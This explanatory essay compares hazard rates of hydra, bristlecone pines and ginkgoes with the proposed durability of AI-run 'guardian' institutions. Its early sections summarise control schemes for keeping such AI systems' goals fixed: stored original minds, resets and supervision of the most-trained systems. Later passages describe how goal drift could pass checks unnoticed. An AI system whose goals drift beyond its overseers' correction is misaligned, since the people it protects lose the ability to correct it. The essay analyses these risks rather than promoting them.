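# Biological longevity as a reference class for enduring guardians

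## What an enduring guardian is and how lifespans are compared

An enduring guardian is an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, meant to protect humanity from catastrophe over very long periods. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from research on the long-term future, where several writers hold that advanced AI could make institutions far more durable than any people have run so far. They have millions of years in mind. Human history offers no examples on that scale (writing is only about five thousand years old), but biology does. Some species have lasted for millions of years, and unbroken lines of cells go back billions. Whether these cases are relevant to a guardian depends on what exactly its proponents claim for it, and on whether the lifespans of an animal, a species and a machine can be compared fairly.

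### The claim that AI could hold a goal for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means for them an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume anything smarter than that. Given AGI, they argue for three things:

- People could preserve a very detailed specification of values far into the future without losing any of it.
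- With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them, or until the values themselves say to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military power agreed to set up such an institution and arm it, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

In rough outline, the proposal has an institution store its goal as one or more whole minds, which can judge cases that the drafters of written rules never imagined. The institution keeps copies in many places and uses digital error correction to repair damaged data. Keeping the goal stable is harder in working AI systems, because they have to learn about the world and learning might change their goals. So the institution boots up fresh copies of the original minds to rule on any novel dilemma, briefs them in different ways and compares their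 verdicts. It also resets working systems to a tested state whenever the job allows, and has systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned the most. It relies on dominance over human enemies, with enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

They think storing the information and fending off disruption both seem "solid". They are less certain that the AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of goal drift (gradual change in what a guardian pursues while the guardian itself continues to exist). On duration, they are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long by stagnating completely. With no growth or new technology, no case would arise that the old values couldn't settle. They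 are less confident about billions or trillions of years, because the institution would have to leave Earth, which takes technology that a stagnant society may lack, and it might encounter aliens or physical events that nobody can predict today. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20% that it is feasible.

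That 20% is the probability they give to such a society being possible at all, not the chance that any particular one survives. The paper is about feasibility and says little about whether anyone would build such a society. It takes the same approach to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that their developers intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The paper argues that people could probably solve alignment with enough time and investment, partly because a dominant institution could make do with human-level systems and with slow, expensive methods of checking them, but it leaves open whether anyone will.

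The argument covers institutions with almost any goal, good or bad, and a guardian is a special case. One of the paper's examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. According to the paper, many groups might want to rule out some catastrophes permanently because even one would be too many.

### The singleton, and later restatements

Before the paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He used the term singleton for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine Bostrom imagines is very close to a guardian,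 because it would work almost unnoticed to enforce a few background conditions that guarantee security.

Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", but spends only a couple of sentences on why, citing surveillance and mind control that would keep internal challengers from emerging. He spends longer on the danger that all "the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better. A bad singleton has no neighbours to do any of this.

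Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether the power to prevent every threat is even coherent. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. Finnveden and his co-authors accept something similar when they list the eventual end of usable resources among the limits on even a dominant institution. This would matter for a claim of literal permanence, but it hardly matters for a guardian that needs to last a million years, since the guardian only has to delay such threats for that long.

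The main recent restatement is the philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, gives that AGI control over law enforcement and the military, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original from time to time to check that its working successors haven't strayed. He compares this to the US Supreme Court being able to call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, extends the point to agreements between parties, which could be set up to run indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. Such permanence is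 therefore also a risk in a guardian, because the people it protects might come to regret the arrangement.

### The reference class problem

The natural way to start estimating how likely a guardian is to last a million years is to find similar things and count how many of them lasted. But everything belongs to many classes, and the classes give different odds. For example, sixty-year-olds, violinists and smokers have different death rates, and the statistics alone don't determine which rate applies to a sixty-year-old violinist who smokes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one.

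Narrowing the reference class usually helps, as long as the class still has members. The narrowest class for a guardian is AI-run institutions built to last, and none of these has a track record. A base rate therefore has to come from a broader class, and much of the disagreement about guardians is about which broader class to use.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI in the long run, bases his argument on software. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it from a podcast, guaranteeing safety permanently would mean creating the most complex program ever written and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and no complex program has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. But a guardian doesn't obviously need to be free of bugs. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for occasional mistakes, provided they are accidents rather than sabotage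 and the rest of the system can catch them and adapt. Yampolskiy's better point is that systems that modify themselves can store parts of their code in the environment, where proofs about the original program no longer apply.

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) classes the singleton as a system under rigid top-down control. It argues that virtually all such systems create pressure to challenge or redistribute that control, whereas stability in nature comes mostly from decentralised parts that cooperate. This may be right about rigid systems, but Bostrom's singleton doesn't have to be rigid. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does, and could deliberately maintain internal diversity.

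Another candidate is intelligent life. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, mass extinctions have not preferentially spared the cleverer species, and general intelligence produces existential threats of its own. The strength of this comparison depends on how many species count as generally intelligent. Under a strict definition, the only living example is *Homo sapiens*, which is not yet extinct. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a lineage can last without intelligence, but much weaker evidence that intelligence shortens a lineage's life.

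States are the most obvious reference class and the least encouraging. Both *AGI and Lock-in* and MacAskill's essay reply that states have fallen for reasons, such as the deaths of leaders, that need not apply to an AI-run institution. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling into one slot. The comparison shows that past instability need not continue, but by itself it gives no reason to think that the instability is about to end.

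The reply about states is partly right, however. Whether a class's record is relevant depends on whether its members lasted or ended because of something a guardian would share, not on how closely they resemble one. Applying this to living things requires finding out why they last and having a common measure of how long they last.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

That measure is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that something still in existence ends. Call it *h*. The survival curve *S(t)* gives the chance of still being around at time *t*. If the hazard is constant, then in each short interval *dt* a fraction *h·dt* of the survivors drops out, so that *dS/dt = −hS*. Starting from *S(0) = 1*, the solution is

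*S(t) = exp(−ht)*

and the mean lifespan is 1/*h*.

Suppose a guardian needs a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Setting exp(−*h* × 1,000,000) = 0.9 gives *h* = −ln(0.9)/1,000,000, or about 1.05 in 10 million per year. A guardian with that hazard would have a mean lifespan of about 9.5 million years, more than nine times the target.

| Constant hazard per year | Mean lifespan | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
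|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.005% | about 1 in 10^4343 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1.05 in 10 million | 9.5 million years | 99.99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 99.999% | 99% |

The top row is about right for a class of states that last a century on average, which is roughly how long the Aztec empire stood. The middle row has a real counterpart too. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk this century of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. Spread evenly, that is 1 in a million per year, nearly ten times the allowance of 1.05 in 10 million. A guardian exposed only to that hazard would have a 37% chance of reaching a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI civilisation would be much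 hardier than a human one, since it wouldn't catch biological diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust blocked out the sun. It would need to be hardier, because hazards from separate causes add up and the allowance has to cover war and sabotage as well as asteroids.

The thousand-year column shows why human history is so little help here. Survival in the last four rows ranges only from 99% to 99.999%, while the same hazards give anything from almost no chance to near certainty over a million years. Even a thousand-year record with no endings would barely help distinguish them. To be 95% confident that a constant hazard is below the target, an observer would need about 28 million years of records without a single ending, summed across all members of the class. No human record comes close to that total, which is equivalent to 28,000 institutions all surviving for a thousand years.

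### Whether the hazard rises, and how high it is

Discussions of long life often merge two separate questions: whether the hazard rises with age, and how high it is to begin with. Answering one does not answer the other. The first question is about senescence, which biologists define as a rise in the risk of death, or a fall in fertility, with age after maturity. They use the term negligible senescence when the risk of death shows no measurable rise.

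If a system never ages but has a constant hazard of 1% a year, half of all such systems will be gone within 70 years. Another system might age, with a hazard that starts at one in a billion per year and doubles every 100,000 years. Its hazard rises about a thousandfold over a million years, yet it has an 86% chance of surviving that long. (When the hazard changes over time, the total hazard accumulated up to time *t* replaces *ht* in the formula.) *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AGI systems wouldn't age, but this settles at most the first question, whether the hazard rises with age. The claim about the level of the hazard rests mainly on copies kept in many places.

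A hazard can also fall with age, and MacAskill relies on this in his idea of lock-in escape velocity. A world government very probably survives for 10 years. In that time it finds the means to make another 20 very probable, then another 40, and so on. He gives no number for "very probably", but the result depends on it. Passing a million years takes 17 of these doubling periods. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9 to the 17th power, or about 17%. That is far higher than it would be with a constant hazard of 10% per decade, but it still falls towards zero as more periods pass. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the government needs about a 99.4% chance of surviving each period. To have any chance of lasting forever, it must also reduce its chance of failure from one period to the next. If that chance started at 10% and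 halved each time, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

The argument has another gap besides the arithmetic. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) applies the same mechanism to pauses for reflection, and one reader, Jacob Watts, commented that the version about governments seems to assume that their motivations stay constant. Power helps a ruler gather more power, but the ruler may not still want the same things several periods later.

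When a guardian's hazard is uncertain, its chance of survival should be calculated for each possible hazard and then averaged, weighted by how likely each hazard is. If someone thinks a guardian is equally likely to be shoddy, with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per year, or sound, with a hazard of 1 in 100 million, they should put its chance of lasting a million years at about 50%, nearly all of it from the sound case. Averaging the two hazards first gives about 1 in 2,000 per year, which wrongly puts the chance at practically zero. If the guardian is still there after 10,000 years, it is almost certainly sound, so its prospects look much better than they did at the start, although nothing about it has improved. Similarly, the death rate in a population of animals or trees can fall with age because the frail ones die early, even if no individual is getting any safer.

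### Three questions for each case

Three questions about each living thing help compare it with a guardian: what unit persists, what hazard does it face, and what about it stays the same?

The unit of persistence is the thing whose survival is counted. It could be an individual, a species, the whole of life, or a lineage, which is a line of descent by copying that continues as its members are replaced. The same facts can give very different hazards depending on this choice. Suppose a guardian is kept as four copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the operators replace any failed copy at the year's end. The annual hazard is 1 in 100 for one copy but, if failures are independent, 1 in 100 million for the set of four, which is well within the target. If an event that destroys all four also happens once in a million years on average, the set's hazard rises to about 1 in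 a million, and adding more copies won't reduce it.

Once the unit is clear, its hazard has a level and a direction. For most living things, the level depends on both the organism and its surroundings. An animal's death rate in a laboratory tank may be very different from its death rate in a pond.

The most important question about a guardian is what stays the same over time, and you can't tell that from its lifespan alone. MacAskill thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular individual or regime. He is also uneasy with the term "lock-in", partly because a society can be locked into a path along which it keeps changing. The part of a guardian that has to stay fixed is its goal of protecting people. If that goal drifts while the guardian keeps operating, the result is Bostrom's bad singleton, with nobody outside to correct it. The allowance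 of 1.05 in 10 million per year therefore has to cover both the chance that the guardian stops existing and the chance that it stops protecting people.

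## Hydra, an animal whose risk of death does not rise with age

Hydra are freshwater animals a few millimetres long that live attached to stones and plants in ponds. A hydra is a polyp, an animal with a tube-shaped body that has a foot at one end and a mouth ringed by tentacles at the other. The walls of the tube are two cell layers thick. A hydra usually reproduces by budding, in which a small copy grows out of its side and drops off. Hydra are among the best-documented animals that don't appear to age, so they are a good test of how much not ageing would help a guardian endure.

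### The laboratory studies

Biologists had long suspected that hydra escape ageing by constantly renewing their tissues, but nobody had published supporting data until 1998. That year, Daniel Martínez's *Mortality patterns suggest lack of senescence in hydra* reported on three groups he had followed for four years. Very few of the animals died, and the survivors showed no sign of reproducing less. But four years may be too short for ageing to show, so Martínez joined a much larger study.

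*Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra* (Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues, 2015) covered 2,256 hydra from two closely related species. The animals belonged to 12 cohorts (groups set up and monitored together), nine in Rostock, Germany, and three in California. Over about eight years, the researchers recorded more than 3.9 million days of observation, or nearly 11,000 years of hydra life. Each polyp in Rostock had its own dish of water at 18°C, and staff used fine pipettes to place brine shrimp on its tentacles three times a week.

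The death rate didn't rise with age in any of the 12 cohorts. According to *Evolution*, Archer and Hosken's commentary on the study, about one hydra in 167 died each year in ten of the cohorts, and the rate was lower in the other two. Budding rates varied with conditions such as the food supply but didn't systematically fall as the animals got older.

These death rates exclude accidents, which a guardian's hazard would have to include. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Forever Young* (2015) explains that the researchers calculated the rates from natural deaths, of which there were about five a year. Most of the hydra that died did so by accident, when they stuck to the lid of the dish and dried out or when somebody dropped them. Excluding accidents makes sense in a study of ageing, but it understates the total risk, even in a laboratory devoted to keeping the animals alive.

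### The age of a clone and the age of a polyp

Schaible and colleagues give cohort ages of up to 41 years, but these are the ages of clones, not individual polyps. A clone, or genet, is all the polyps that descend by budding from one fertilised egg. The Rostock cohorts came from clones that were already more than 33 years old when the study began. The researchers watched individual polyps for only about eight years, by which time the clones had reached 41.

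The clone's age is still useful evidence because a bud, unlike a fertilised egg, starts with about a fifth of its parent's 50,000 to 100,000 cells and whatever damage they carry. If damage built up in a clone, polyps from an old clone should die faster than polyps from a young one. One of the California cohorts came from a clone less than a year old, and its polyps died no more slowly than the others. This suggests that a clone can go on for decades without deteriorating, but it doesn't extend the record for a single polyp beyond eight years.

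### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

The best-known figure for hydra's lifespan, 1,400 years, comes from *Diversity of ageing across the tree of life* by Jones, Scheuerlein and colleagues (2014), who compared death rates and fertility in 46 species. To put short and long lives on one scale, they ended each species' curves at the age that only 5% of adults reach. The 1,400 years is their estimate of that age for laboratory hydra.

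The estimate assumes that the annual death rate, *h*, stays constant for 1,400 years. If 5% of the animals are alive at the end, then exp(−1,400*h*) = 0.05, which gives *h* = 0.0021, or about one death per 467 animals a year. The mean lifespan would be 467 years. Schaible and colleagues later made the same kind of projection for their own cohorts. A University of Waikato blog post quotes them as saying that 5% of the animals would still be alive after 494 to 3,376 years, depending on the death rate used.

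Eight years of data can't rule out a slow rise in the risk of death. If the risk started at 1 in 467 a year and doubled every hundred years, it would rise by about 6% over eight years, too little to detect from a few dozen natural deaths. Yet 5% of the animals would then reach only about 340 years, compared with 1,400 if the risk stayed constant. Ralf Schaible himself doesn't believe hydra live forever. "I think immortality is impossible," he told Wilhelm (2015), in *A Hint of Immortality*.

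Hydra can start reproducing when they are 5 to 10 days old, which is a decent reason to doubt that they begin to age late in life. Most theories expect deterioration to begin soon after maturity, and eight years is roughly 300 to 600 times the age at which hydra can first reproduce. If they do start to age at some later point, the delay needs explaining. The evidence for constant mortality over eight years is strong, but extending that to 1,400 years relies mostly on the lack of any known reason for mortality to change.

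### How a hydra keeps renewing itself

A hydra stays in working order by replacing its parts before they get old. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Stem cells, which can divide and also turn into specialised cells, keep dividing in the middle of the body throughout the animal's life. Hydra have three lines of them. Two lines form the outer and inner layers of the body. The third line, the interstitial cells, produces nerve cells, stinging cells, gland cells, eggs and sperm.
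2. New cells push their neighbours towards the tentacles and the foot, where these specialise.
3. The oldest cells drop off at the ends of the body. Other cells leave in buds, so the adult stays about the same size.

The interstitial cells divide every 24 to 30 hours, and the cells of the two body layers divide every three or four days. The whole animal replaces its cells in about 20 days, so an eight-year-old polyp has no tissue that old. The 20-day figure comes from earlier work described in *Hydra has mammal-like mutation rates facilitating fast adaptation despite its nonaging phenotype* (Sahm, Riege and colleagues, 2024).

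A hydra can renew itself partly because its body is simple. It has only about a dozen types of cell and no organ too intricate to rebuild while in use. A fragment with 1% of the body's mass can regrow a complete animal. In humans, many nerve cells have to last a lifetime, and replacing them all every three weeks would presumably destroy whatever the person had learned.

Hydra's lack of a separate germline also helps. In most familiar animals, the cells that will become eggs and sperm separate early from the soma, the rest of the body, so the soma can wear out without harming the next generation's genes. A hydra's interstitial cells produce both body cells and eggs or sperm, and even its body wall cells can pass directly into a bud, so failing to maintain these cells would harm its descendants.

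Besides replacing its cells, a hydra must maintain the cells that divide. One way it does this is autophagy, in which a cell breaks down and recycles its own damaged components. In *Conditional Senescence and Longevity Mechanisms in Early-Branching Metazoans*, Russo, Udroiu and colleagues (2026) review experiments that reduced the activity of a gene needed for autophagy in *Hydra vulgaris*, a species that doesn't normally age. The polyps shrank, regenerated badly and died sooner. The evidence is weaker for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes. Hydra stem cells produce plenty of it, but nobody has yet shown that the animals would age without it.

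### Why theories of ageing did not expect this

The standard evolutionary argument for ageing starts from the fact that even an animal that never deteriorates will eventually die of something. If it breeds at a steady rate and faces a constant hazard of death *h*, it produces a share exp(−*hx*) of its expected lifetime offspring after age *x*. This share measures how strongly natural selection favours keeping the animal healthy beyond that age.

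Selection weakens quickly with age in wild hydra, because an adult in a pond survives only a few weeks on average. If its mean lifespan is four weeks, only about two in a million of its expected offspring come after its first year. A mutation that killed every hydra at the age of one would therefore barely reduce reproduction, and selection would have very little power to remove it.

Biologists have built three main theories on this argument:

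- In Peter Medawar's theory (1952), mutations that do harm late in life accumulate because selection is too weak to remove them.
- In George Williams's theory (1957), selection favours genes that help early in life even if they do damage later.
- In Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory (1977), selection favours spending limited resources on early reproduction, at the cost of repairing a body that will probably die soon anyway.

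William Hamilton put the underlying argument into mathematics in 1966. He later wrote that senescence was inevitable even in the "farthest reaches of almost any bizarre universe". By this argument, hydra should be a clear example of senescence, because their lives in the wild are so short. Schaible and colleagues conclude that their data falsify any theory in which every species deteriorates after maturity.

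The result is easy to reconcile with Kirkwood's theory. The theory applies only to species that separate the germline from the soma, as both Jones and colleagues and Archer and Hosken point out, and hydra don't. The result is harder to reconcile with Medawar's and Williams's theories, which predict that ageing starts shortly after maturity. Their defenders can say that eight years isn't long enough to detect ageing in hydra, but they still have to explain why it would start so much later than predicted.

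A more promising reply is that hydra avoid ageing as a side effect of a trait that selection favours for other reasons. Predators such as snails bite pieces off hydra, and pond conditions are often harsh, so even a young polyp benefits from the ability to rebuild its body. An animal that rebuilds itself every three weeks has no obvious way to do this well when young and badly when old. Selection for short-term survival could therefore produce a body that lasts for centuries in a safe tank, even if selection on old hydra is as weak as Hamilton thought. Sahm and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Schaible and colleagues suggest instead that longer adult lives may increase lifetime reproduction more than faster budding would, but this seems hard to reconcile with hydra dying after a few weeks in the wild.

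Annette Baudisch also challenged Hamilton's mathematics in 2005, showing that the strength of selection can stay constant or even increase with age under other reasonable measures. This is especially relevant to species that keep growing, because their older members can be bigger and more fertile. It explains less about hydra, whose adults stay the same size.

The dispute is still open, but its outcome doesn't affect the narrower lesson for guardians, which is that a complex thing doesn't have to wear out just because its parts do. A hydra's parts wear out constantly, yet the animal shows no measurable ageing because it replaces them in time.

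### Conditions under which hydra do die

The laboratory kept out nearly everything that kills hydra in a pond: predators, disease, hunger and extreme temperatures. A mean lifespan of four weeks corresponds to a hazard of about 13 a year, roughly 2,000 times the laboratory rate of 1 in 167. The animals repair themselves equally well in both places, so nearly all of the difference comes from their surroundings. In Rostock, a team worked for years to keep the polyps safe, and a guardian would have to provide that protection for itself.

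Self-repair can also fail when conditions change. Some strains of another species, *Hydra oligactis*, bud without any sign of ageing at about 18°C. When researchers move them to around 10°C, these strains switch to sexual reproduction, lose many of their stem cells, stop regenerating and die within a few months. *Hydra's Lasting Partnership with Microbes* reports that mortality in one strain of *Hydra vulgaris* doesn't change even after several rounds of sexual reproduction, so sex isn't fatal to hydra in general. Other strains of *Hydra oligactis* also recover after the same drop in temperature.

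Russo and colleagues describe a difference between the strains that may help explain this. The cold-sensitive strains are bad at starting autophagy in both their outer and inner body layers, even before they are cooled. Nobody has shown that this defect causes the decline, since the loss of stem cells or the cold itself might come first. But someone who watched these polyps only in warm water would record no ageing and miss the defect. Operators who tested a guardian for a long time under only one set of conditions could miss a defect in the same way.

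Hydra can also develop tumours, in which cells keep multiplying instead of maturing. Constant cell division keeps the animal young, but it can allow cells that escape normal control to spread.

### A body that lasts while its genome changes

Until recently, a low mutation rate was a reasonable guess for why hydra live so long. Among mammals, longer-lived species tend to have lower mutation rates, and in one comparison humans had both the longest lives and the lowest rate. In a 2015 press release, the institute suggested that hydra quickly expel mutated cells, so damage has little chance to build up.

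Sahm and colleagues tested this on strain 105, a clone that descends from a single female caught in 1973 and has reproduced only by budding since. They sequenced the DNA of six stem cells from one polyp and looked for mutations that had arisen since the clone's founding egg. They found that hydra mutate at least as often per cell division as humans do. The interstitial cells had mutations at about one in 5,770 DNA positions after an estimated 14,000 divisions.

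The estimate depends on when the egg was fertilised, which nobody observed. If it happened long before 1973, the cells had more time to mutate and the true rate is lower than estimated. But the rate for the body-layer cells would fall below the human rate only if fertilisation happened more than 20 years before the capture, and the rate for the interstitial cells only if it happened more than 200 years ago. Such long gaps are unlikely, because wild hydra usually switch to sexual reproduction when conditions get worse.

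The researchers also sequenced a mother and eight of her buds, produced between 2006 and 2018. If she had been getting rid of damaged cells through her buds, the buds might have shown it. Each bud differed from her at about 90 to 110 positions, and the number of differences was not linked to when it had budded. The team found no evidence that she was passing on her damage.

Some of the mutations appear to have been useful. In the wild, selection had strongly protected the genes for 274 biological processes against protein-altering mutations. One was organ regeneration, where only one of 17 mutations altered a protein. During the clone's decades in captivity, however, 28 processes had more protein-altering mutations than chance alone would predict. The clearest case was the production of nerve cells, where all 11 mutations altered a protein. Sahm and colleagues suggest that the animals were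 adapting to laboratory food, and that other changes spread because they helped some cell lines to outgrow others. The findings for individual processes are uncertain because they rest on few mutations and the team compared hundreds of processes. Across the whole genome, selection in captivity still removed more protein-altering changes than it favoured.

This is the fact about hydra most relevant to a guardian's goal. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that a guardian compare its working systems with a stored original. Hydra have no such original, and a changed cell line persists as long as it divides well and the polyp keeps feeding and budding. The animal can therefore stay healthy for decades while its genetic instructions change. If a guardian's operators checked only that it was still running well, its goal could drift in the same way without failing any of their checks.

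### Other animals that barely age

Hydra are unusual mainly because their death rate is both flat and low, two traits that don't generally go together. Across the 46 species they studied, Jones and colleagues found only a very weak link between how long a species lives and how sharply its death rate rises with age, and that link could easily be due to chance. The collared flycatcher, a small songbird, for example, has a roughly constant death rate in adulthood, yet only 5% of adults are still alive after five years.

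The death rate of desert tortoises falls throughout adult life, probably because they keep growing and predators find a large tortoise harder to kill. Naked mole-rats, burrowing rodents about as big as mice, are the usual example of a mammal whose death rate does not rise with age. Records of captive colonies show little or no rise, and some individuals live for more than 30 years, which is exceptionally long for such a small rodent but less than half a human lifetime.

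### The chance of lasting ten thousand years

Hydra in the laboratory combine a flat death rate with expert care, so their chance of surviving for a long time shows how much those advantages are worth. Wilhelm gives the death rate in Rostock as about one in 220 a year. At a constant hazard of 1/220, the chance that one polyp lasts 10,000 years is

*S*(10,000) = exp(−10,000/220) = exp(−45.5) ≈ 2 × 10^−20

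or about 2 in 10^20. The other published estimates give very different odds, but none of them gives a single polyp much hope:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths per year | Age that 5% would reach | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 12 cohorts in the 2015 study | 1 in 167 | 500 years | 1 in 10^26 |
| Wilhelm's figure for Rostock | 1 in 220 | 660 years | 2 in 10^20 |
| Jones and colleagues | 1 in 467 | 1,400 years | 1 in 2 billion |
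| Lowest rate in the 2015 study | 1 in 1,127 | 3,376 years | 1 in 7,000 |

Ten thousand years is a hundredth of the million-year target. Wilhelm's rate is about 43,000 times the highest rate that would give a guardian a 90% chance of reaching that target, and even the lowest rate in the table is more than 8,000 times too high. Slowing ageing can't make up the difference, because these figures already assume no ageing. A guardian would need either a far lower hazard or a way to replace the individuals that die.

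Large numbers don't help a clone last much longer unless budding replaces the polyps that die. If a billion polyps started out together at an annual hazard of 1 in 220 and never budded, the last would die after about 4,700 years on average. The Rostock polyps produced more than 30,000 buds in about nine years, far more than enough to make up for the deaths. Laboratories around the world now keep strain 105, so a fire in the Rostock basement could kill every polyp there without ending the clone.

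## Bristlecone pines, which can live almost five thousand years

Researchers projected the long lives of hydra from eight years of observation, but they can count a tree's years directly, because a tree in a seasonal climate usually adds one ring of wood a year. The oldest trees dated this way are Great Basin bristlecone pines (*Pinus longaeva*), which grow high in the mountains of eastern California, Nevada and Utah. Neale, Zimin and colleagues (2026), in *A reference genome sequence for the exceptionally long-lived Great Basin bristlecone pine*, give the age of one living tree, Methuselah, as 4,857 years in 2025. Another, Prometheus, was more than 4,800 years old when a researcher felled it in 1964. A third tree's provisional age of 5,065 years is unconfirmed. By comparison, the longest-lived animals, the quahog clam and the Greenland shark, reach about 500 years at most, according to *Growing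 old while staying young*, a review of ageing in plants.

Although a bristlecone pine can live almost five thousand years, the oldest living cells in a tree are no more than about 150 years old, according to the Gymnosperm Database, a reference site on conifers and their relatives. Most of an old trunk is dead wood under a thin living layer. Unlike a hydra, which sheds its old cells, the tree relies on this dead wood for support. To last for thousands of years, it needs living tissue that keeps renewing itself and dead wood that doesn't rot.

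### Tests for ageing in very old trees

Lanner and Connor (2001), in *Does bristlecone pine senesce?*, compared trees between 23 and 4,713 years old. They looked for three kinds of deterioration:

- Old trees might be worse at moving water and nutrients. To check this, they examined the tissue made by the vascular cambium, a layer of dividing cells under the bark that adds wood on its inner side and food-carrying tissue on its outer side. One of their measures was the diameter of the tracheids, the hollow cells that carry water.
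- The shoots of old trees might grow less each year. They measured how many new segments the shoots produced and how far these lengthened.
- Harmful mutations might have built up. They compared pollen viability, seed weight, germination, the growth of seedlings and the frequency of apparent mutations.

None of these measures had a statistically significant relationship with age. Lanner and Connor concluded that "the concept of senescence does not apply to these trees".

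The data are too limited to support that claim. Very few trees are more than 4,000 years old, and in a small sample the ordinary differences between trees can hide a real decline. Suppose researchers weigh the seeds of ten ancient trees and ten young ones, and seed weight has a standard deviation of 30% among trees of the same age. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if it were about 40% or larger.

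Comparing living trees also leaves out the dead ones. If some bristlecones start to fail at 3,000 years, most of those may be gone by 4,000, and a sample of 4,000-year-old trees will mostly contain ones that stayed healthy. Healthy tissue is also only indirect evidence about fertility or the risk of death. Good seeds don't show how many a tree produces, or whether old trees die more often than younger ones. Measuring the death rate would take generations of researchers. If each ancient tree had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying per year, only about five out of a hundred would die in 50 years.

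Still, the study is good evidence against a large decline in the living tissue. Its oldest tree was close to the greatest age known for the species, so the researchers didn't miss a late collapse by sampling only younger trees.

### Munné-Bosch's objection and the ginkgo study

According to *Despite debate, even the world's oldest trees are not immortal* (2020), Sergi Munné-Bosch, a plant biologist at the University of Barcelona, thinks that old trees age, but so slowly that people can hardly see it. The university's *The secrets of long-lived trees* (2020) summarises his view that the oldest trees owe their long lives to slow growth, regeneration and tolerance of stress. These could delay deterioration for thousands of years without stopping it.

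He was responding partly to a study of ginkgoes, another very long-lived tree. For *Multifeature analyses of vascular cambial cells reveal longevity mechanisms*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2020) took cores from 34 female trees, the oldest about 1,350 years old. They then compared nine trees in detail, three from each of three age groups.

| Average for each group | About 20 years old | About 200 years old | About 600 years old |
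|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a growth ring | 3.81 mm | 2.41 mm | 1.53 mm |
| Layers of cells in the cambium | 11.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Area of a leaf | 24.9 cm² | 24.6 cm² | 24.7 cm² |
| Seeds that germinated | 56.3% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| Active genes of one disease-resistance class | 402 | 412 | 401 |

The total area of wood that the trees added each year didn't fall. Their rings narrowed because the same amount of wood makes a thinner ring around a thicker trunk. Genes for autophagy, the recycling of damaged cell parts, which some hydra strains do poorly, were about equally active in all three groups, but genes for cell division were less active in the older trees. Wang and colleagues proposed that continuous growth lets ginkgoes "escape senescence at the whole-plant level".

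Ginkgoes studied at 600 years old had not clearly deteriorated, which fits the idea that long-lived trees don't age. But the study could have missed ageing that appears later in life. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Trees Live for Thousands of Years, but Can They Cheat Death?*, Munné-Bosch objected that 600 years is only about half of a ginkgo's maximum lifespan and that there are too few trees over 1,000 years old to study. The fraction may be even smaller, since Batalova and Krutovsky (2023) write in *Genetic and Epigenetic Mechanisms of Longevity in Forest Trees* that some ginkgoes live for three or even four thousand years.

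The data are also consistent with very slow ageing. Germination was less than two percentage points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest, a difference that could easily be chance with three trees in each group. But if the decline were real and continued at the same pace, only about 42% of a 5,000-year-old tree's seeds would germinate. The cambium was more than one cell layer thinner in the third group than in the second. At that rate it would be gone at around 1,750 years, though the loss had already slowed sharply after the first 200 years and might stop altogether.

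Richard Dixon, a co-author of the study, mentioned further limits in Discover's *Scientists Are Probing How Ginkgo Trees Stay Youthful for Hundreds of Years*. The team looked for signs of ageing only in the cambium, and measured the activity of genes for protective compounds, not the compounds themselves. According to *Dynamics of Functional Traits and Molecular Regulation in the Vascular Cambium*, a 2026 study of the Japanese pagoda tree, it is still unclear whether the cambium of ancient trees is slowly declining or adapting.

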